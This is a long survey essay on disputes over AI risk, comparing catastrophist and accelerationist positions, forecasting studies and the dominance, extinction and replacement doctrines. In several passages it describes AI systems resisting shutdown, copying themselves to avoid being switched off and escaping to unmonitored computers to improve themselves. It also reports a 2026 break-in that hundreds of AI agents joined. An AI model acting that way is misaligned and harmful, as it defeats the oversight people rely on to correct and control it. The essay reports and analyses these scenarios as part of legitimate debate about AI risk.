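| *Deep Utopia* | What could make life worth living once practical problems are solved | Who governs, and how to get there |

A bargain with AI is a destination, so it succeeds only if people reach that particular arrangement and it is a good one. Pluralism and waypoints are processes, so people can correct mistakes along the way. But even a process needs some lasting rules. For example, a society that wants to forbid permanent decisions has to make that ban very hard to change.

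The idea of extrapolated preferences comes mainly from Yudkowsky, who called his version coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would act only where humanity's wishes would largely agree after further thought. The proposal is more modest than his vision of beings of light because it lets everyone shape the future, but it requires enormous trust in the first programmers.

The post's most useful criticism is that nearly all these visions leave out the transition, the dangerous years when AI is taking over research and nobody has settled who will hold power. Company leaders who talk about curing cancer and clean energy, as Amodei does in his predictions, also avoid saying who would be in charge afterwards. An organiser writing in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* thought the best plan so far was basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

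Some catastrophists have started to fill this gap. In July 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* published a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Tremlett (2026) introduced it to the Effective Altruism Forum as a best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence, rather than a straightforward prediction.

### What would change for each side

MacAskill's formula multiplies the chance of survival (S) by the value of the future if we survive (F), which makes the design of any halt to AI much more important to its supporters. Suppose S is 80 percent, F is 10 percent, and a treaty would raise S to 90 percent. If the inspectors' powers made dictatorship more likely and reduced F below 8.9 percent, the treaty would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks the treaty would raise S from 10 percent to 90 could accept a fall in F to about 1.1 percent. The more likely people think extinction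 is, the weaker the safeguards they have reason to accept, so supporters who disagree about the risk may also disagree about safeguards.

MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years, and Intelsat, an international satellite network. Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreements with permanent ones after nine years, and the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network. An expiry date might worry MIRI, which thinks alignment could take generations, but a treaty could make renewal easy while the danger lasted.

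Supporters of a halt would also need to plan how to use the time it gained. If alignment were solved, developers would know how to give a system values, but not which values to give it or who should decide. A permanent ban would be hard to reconcile with viatopia, because it would close off many possible futures. MacAskill wants to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, which is a smaller demand than MIRI's.

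Accelerationists would like parts of viatopia, since MacAskill's list includes wealth and technology. He also suggests that democracies might remove unnecessary rules on AI to stay ahead of autocracies. But he wants the leader to use its advantage to slow down at the critical moment, and he expects most governments to agree once they face an economy that doubles every six months. If the distant future matters as much as Bostrom claimed in *Astronomical Waste*, a delay of a few years would lose almost nothing by comparison. An accelerationist who counts only people alive today will reject that argument, but still has reason to care who owns the machines when human work is no longer worth paying for.

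MacAskill would also delay large claims on resources in space until people had agreed how to share them. This conflicts with Guillaume Verdon's hope of using as much energy as possible as soon as possible. Andreessen could accept the delay more easily, since most of the abundance he describes is on Earth.

Both sides could support faster work on tools that help people forecast, negotiate and check whether others are keeping their promises. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds these tools useful in nearly every future it covers. They would help governments enforce treaties and help companies make deals. People could still build many of these tools under a halt that applied only to the largest training runs.

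## Where the two sides disagree and what they share

The seven cases lead to demands ranging from a worldwide halt to development at full speed. The table lists the two manifestos in separate rows because Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon hope for different futures.

| Case | What is at stake | Expected course | Demand | Long-run vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Everyone's life | Superintelligence gets the wrong goals and kills everyone | A treaty to halt its development | Hardly mentioned in the book; elsewhere, immortality and life among the stars |
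| *AI 2027* | Survival, and who holds power afterwards | AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent | A pause across the industry, then an international agreement | Two endings, neither of which the authors endorse |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Lives and wealth lost through delay | Markets and technology bring growth, and AI remains a tool | No slowing of AI | Fifty billion people on Earth, very cheap goods, new planets |
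| Verdon and bayeslord's *Notes* | The spread of intelligence | Intelligence grows and leaves biology behind | No central control | Consciousness spreading to the stars in other materials |
| Bostrom's calculation for people now alive | Deaths during a delay, weighed against the risk of extinction | Depends on how dangerous AI is and how fast research makes it safer | No particular policy | Very long and healthy lives |
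| Amodei's essays | An end to most disease, or the end of civilisation | A century of medical progress in about ten years | A slower pace, light rules, no advanced chips for China | Detailed for ten years, then mostly open |
| McCord's critique | People's ability to run their own lives | People may come to depend on machines for their thinking | Gradual reform, and technology that encourages people to reason | Free people who govern themselves |
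| MacAskill's alternative | Most of the value the future could have | Humanity probably survives but misses the best futures | A slower critical period and few permanent decisions | Viatopia, which leaves the final choice open |

People with similar forecasts about AI can still favor different policies. Amodei expects AI to advance about as fast as Kokotajlo does, and builds it anyway. People who disagree about halting AI development may expect different outcomes, want different outcomes, or both. The distinction matters because evidence can settle a disagreement about what AI will do, but people who want different futures have to bargain or vote.

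### Mostly causes and forecasts

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied this disagreement using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of two- to three-hour interviews with scientists and technology leaders. The episodes were released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. At each step DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed to make sense.

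Koçak and colleagues distinguish five kinds of premise. "Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet" is a statement of fact, "AI will outperform every scientist by 2035" is a forecast, and "A system with a goal will resist being switched off" is a causal claim. The other two kinds are value judgments and definitions.

On existential risk, the podcast yielded 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person. The models classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched for the premises that clashed, and counted a clash as a root disagreement if it would remain even after the two speakers settled everything else.

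| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises in the same arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | About 4% | About 5.5% |

Guests spend much of their time on facts but seldom disagree about them. About two-thirds of their root disagreements concern what will happen and what causes what. The method can detect conflicts over values. In a smaller debate, about AI companions, a third of the clashes were over value judgments, because guests disagreed about whether friendship with a machine counts as friendship.

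These figures describe what the guests of one podcast said in public, which may not be why they hold their views. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements into kinds. The researchers also tuned their instructions to this podcast and would have to retune them for another. Each optimistic argument appears in about a hundred pairs, so a few unusual arguments can affect the totals a good deal. After allowing for this, Koçak and colleagues still find that causes account for 6 to 17 percentage points more of the disagreement than their share of the premises would predict.

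The study's 11 percent figure probably understates how much values divide the two camps over policy. The study compares views about how dangerous AI is, and almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Values matter more when people decide what to do about a given danger. For example, at a 5 percent risk of extinction, someone who counts only people now alive may reject a ten-year delay that someone who also counts future generations would welcome.

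### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The main example in the study pairs two computer scientists who gave separate interviews in 2024. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and can manage the real ones. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun makes several objections to views like Yampolskiy's:

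- Superintelligence will not arrive in a single event. Developers will first build systems as clever as a cat and add guardrails as they work upwards.
- Many companies will build AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones. New discoveries will also spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.
- Social animals evolved a desire to dominate, but people have little reason to build one into machines and good reasons to make machines submissive.
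- Engineers made jet engines safe by refining them for decades, without a general theory of safety. A better engine was also a safer one.
- A chatbot adds little to what a would-be maker of bioweapons could find in a library, and it cannot supply laboratory skills.
- When a hostile AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control, he argues, would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. Mathematical proofs can make engineers nearly, but not completely, certain that software is correct, and a program that rewrites itself can keep parts of its code where nobody has checked them. He adds that humanity could not recover from extinction the way a company can recover from a hacking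 attack.

In the models' analysis, LeCun and Yampolskiy have three root disagreements. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AIs could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance. Four other disagreements, including the one over jet engines and perpetual motion, would disappear if they agreed about how gradually AI will improve.

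METR's finding that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before counts somewhat against LeCun on the first of these questions. The break-in of July 2026 counts somewhat against him on the second, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in when they might have stopped it. But those agents all came from one company, and LeCun was imagining systems from many. His point about bioweapons has held up less well, since Anthropic's measurements in 2025 suggested that its models might already give amateurs real help in some areas.

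LeCun also said that guardrails such as "obey humans" would work in the "objective-driven" systems he wants to build, but that language models cannot be controlled this way. Companies have kept building on language models, so his argument is much less reassuring about current AI than about the systems he hopes will replace it.

Yampolskiy sets a very high standard, a guarantee of permanent safety. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but flying is safe enough for most people. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and with LeCun that the risk is manageable, so their conclusions probably do not contradict each other. Yampolskiy's best reply would be that small risks add up. A 0.1 percent chance of disaster each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a thousand years, unless the yearly risk keeps falling.

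Koçak and colleagues also compare Andreessen with Yudkowsky, who disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Andreessen says the arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions. He also thinks they are contradictory because they involve a machine that could destroy the world but would blindly follow a rule. Yudkowsky describes a definite sequence of events, which he regards as a mechanism and Andreessen regards as a story. In it, an AI finds security flaws, escapes to unmonitored computers and improves itself there.

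### Eight weeks of argument

The same difference had appeared in a 2023 experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists suggested by the effective altruism movement and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

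| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

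Neither group changed its estimates much, and the discussion did not cause all of the change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

The two groups also did not expect very different things in the next few years. They searched for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would report that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow their 22.7-point disagreement by only about 1.2 percentage points. To illustrate a fairly informative question, the institute describes a sceptic whose estimate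 starts at 1 percent. Bad news might raise it to 3.4 percent, still far below 20 percent, and good news might lower it to 0.4 percent.

The groups disagreed much more about the longer term. They differed on when AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well societies would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents, which died out after a more intelligent species arrived.

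The two sides agree more in the table's last row than in the headline figures, but that row covers much broader outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a world in which people survive but are miserable. The forecasts for 2100 covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so they left out a future in which people live comfortably under machines they cannot overrule. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

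The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and larger attempt, the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chances at the mathematics Olympiad. There too, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

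The superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad is a reason to trust them less on how fast AI will advance, but it is weak evidence about who is right on extinction. The specialists also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and someone who correctly predicts what an AI will be able to do may still be wrong about what goals it will have.

### Newer forecasts

The institute has since set up a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whom it questions repeatedly over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that nearly all the panel's forecasts were far more modest than AI company heads' claims of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. By October 2026 an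 OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. Like the Olympiad result, this suggests that even well-informed forecasters have tended to expect too little from AI, at least in mathematics.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI improves slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Even though such a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, these estimates are well below MIRI's 90 percent. But the experts think a catastrophe would be five times as likely under the rapid progress accelerationists want. They also gave a roughly one in four chance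 that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

The panel's forecasts of AI's benefits give accelerationists some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel expects rapid progress to bring more than a million fewer deaths from disease and add ten years to life expectancy. That would be a huge achievement, but it is far less than the very long lives on which Bostrom's case for speed depends, or the doubled lifespan that Amodei predicts.

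All such figures are fragile. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* because one question had asked panellists to predict how others would answer, and the institute had reported the results as the chances of the events themselves. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability can express what people know. It uses the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. Counting only the certain star gives a one in six chance of rolling a star, while counting every possible star gives four in six. Both answers follow correctly from the same information. CSET suggests reporting both numbers, so that decision-makers can see how much of an estimate reflects ignorance. Differences of this kind may explain some of the gap between the 2023 groups' figures of 0.12 percent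 and 20 percent, but probably not all of it.

### Dominance, extinction or replacement

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by what they expect to happen. Co-author Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, but the scheme is also useful to people who disagree with him. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and then dies or becomes permanently powerless. In the replacement doctrine, AI does much of the work people do now, but the economy and the balance of power between countries remain recognisable. In the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else.

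The best-known advocate of the dominance doctrine is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for it in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He and others expect the leading country or company to hand AI research over to AI and move far ahead of its rivals. It would then use its systems to develop weapons, such as huge drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile defences good enough to end nuclear deterrence. With these it could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself and forbid other AI projects. Experts call this position a decisive strategic advantage.

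If AI speeds up research, a small lead could matter a great deal. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast and one country stays six months ahead of another. Its lead would then equal five years of progress at the old rate. That might not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. The leading country would still have to build and test the weapons, and a frightened rival could steal the software, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*, or attack before the weapons were ready.

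Some people who accept the dominance doctrine hope nobody will have to use the advantage. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies is similar. Amadori and colleagues note that such plans come with no confident prediction that the democracies will win, and that even a winning state might not remain stable at home.

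Proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines agree on most points, including how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether the winner of the race to build it will be able to control it. If the winner can, a country that drops out risks being conquered. If not, winning is as bad as losing. Aschenbrenner therefore recommends a race and Yudkowsky recommends a treaty, even though they start from the same forecast.

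Accelerationists don't fit neatly into any of the three groups. Andreessen's picture of AI as a tool belongs to the replacement doctrine, but his warning about China draws on the dominance doctrine. Verdon, like Yudkowsky, expects intelligence to outgrow humanity, but he welcomes it. The two are hard to distinguish in a scheme based only on expectations, even though their aims are sharply opposed. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge.

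### Is the future already decided?

Critics often accuse both camps of treating the future as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev make this criticism in *The Stories We Govern By*, which compares three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR. MIRI puts survival first and relies on governments acting together to secure it. Andreessen wants growth and abundance and relies on entrepreneurs to deliver them. DAIR wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, who should help design it and be free to refuse it.

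Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three views are deterministic in the same way. In each, the future is fixed unless people adopt that view's remedy, whether a global halt, a free market or a redistribution of power. They argue that this determinism hides other options and encourages governments to plan for extremes.

The charge is only partly fair, because both sides assume that people can affect the outcome. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is making a conditional prediction, which would be pointless if the patient had no choice. MIRI's argument has the same form, and Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that it leaves a narrow window for action. Andreessen's fear that regulation will bring stagnation makes sense only if people can stop progress. These writers do share the belief that very few outcomes are possible. That is a different fault, and it applies more to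 MIRI and Andreessen than to *AI 2027*, which has two endings and openly uncertain dates.

Full determinism appears in the dispute, mostly in texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev did not study. Verdon and bayeslord appeal to the will of the universe, and the founders of Mechanize say that AI will inevitably replace workers. Amodei used to justify building AI by saying that others would do so anyway, but he has since begun asking them to slow down. On the catastrophist side, Yudkowsky sounded just as fatalistic in 2022, but he now campaigns for a treaty. Claims of inevitability are more useful to people who are building AI than to people who want to stop it, because a company can avoid blame by saying that the outcome would have happened anyway.

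Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to learn from experience by recording the harm AI does, compensating victims, testing rules on a small scale and revising them. This would work well for most uses of AI. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, and answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and recoverable. MIRI would reply that every failure before such a catastrophe would also be visible and recoverable, so the record so far doesn't rule one out. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave the question open.

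### Do both sides distract from present harms?

DAIR complains that both camps draw attention away from people whom AI already hurts. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, makes a similar criticism, as do the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. While politicians discuss extinction or a cure for cancer, they argue, a faulty program can lead a benefits office to wrongly cut off a family, and no one is responsible for fixing the mistake. Companies may even welcome this debate, because warning of godlike machines makes them sound important and rules about the distant future don't burden them today.

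This argument has some merit, since ministers and journalists have limited time. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious security risks and not on bias. But that decision followed a change in political priorities, and it is hard to know whether talk of extinction caused it.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned people much more to begin with. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both, though it doesn't show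 that legislators and donors can fund work on both.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues think the distraction argument and other common objections have received too little careful study, and they analyze these objections in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. The distraction argument has a logical weakness, because a danger can be real even if talking about it does harm. If there were a one in ten chance of a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people, as the expert panel thinks there would be after rapid progress, preparing for it would hardly be a distraction. The critics therefore need to show that the danger is very small, as many of them believe, but then the disagreement is about the size of the danger rather than about attention.

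The two concerns also overlap in practice. Independent inspections, duties to report accidents and legal liability would help with both faulty benefits software and rogue agents. Cures from faster AI would also matter to poor patients, if they could get them. The conflict is sharper over control of the technology. MIRI's treaty would give more power to the governments that enforce it, Andreessen's programme would give more to companies, and DAIR wants to take power from both.

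### Where the public stands

Most people outside the field hold neither view. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent said they were more excited. Few seem to share Andreessen's enthusiasm, but the half who were more concerned are not necessarily catastrophists. Extinction also ranked low among the public's worries in the Seismic Foundation's research.

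In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the public appeared calmer than the experts in one respect. Respondents estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 35 percent among the public, 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters. In the earlier studies, superforecasters were much less worried than specialists about extinction, so they apparently think serious accidents are normal but human extinction would be extraordinary.

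People who choose to hear the catastrophists' case give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a March talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the 89 people who completed both questionnaires put the risk from unimpeded AI development at a median of 70 percent. But people who attend such a talk are likely to be worried already, so the figure is weak evidence of how persuasive the argument would be to anyone else.

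The public has not divided along party lines either. In Pew's survey, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Koçak and colleagues worry that this could change, and that a dispute now mostly about causes and forecasts could become one about identity and values. Evidence would then persuade fewer people. Both camps' spending on the 2026 elections makes this shift more likely, although each supported candidates from both parties.
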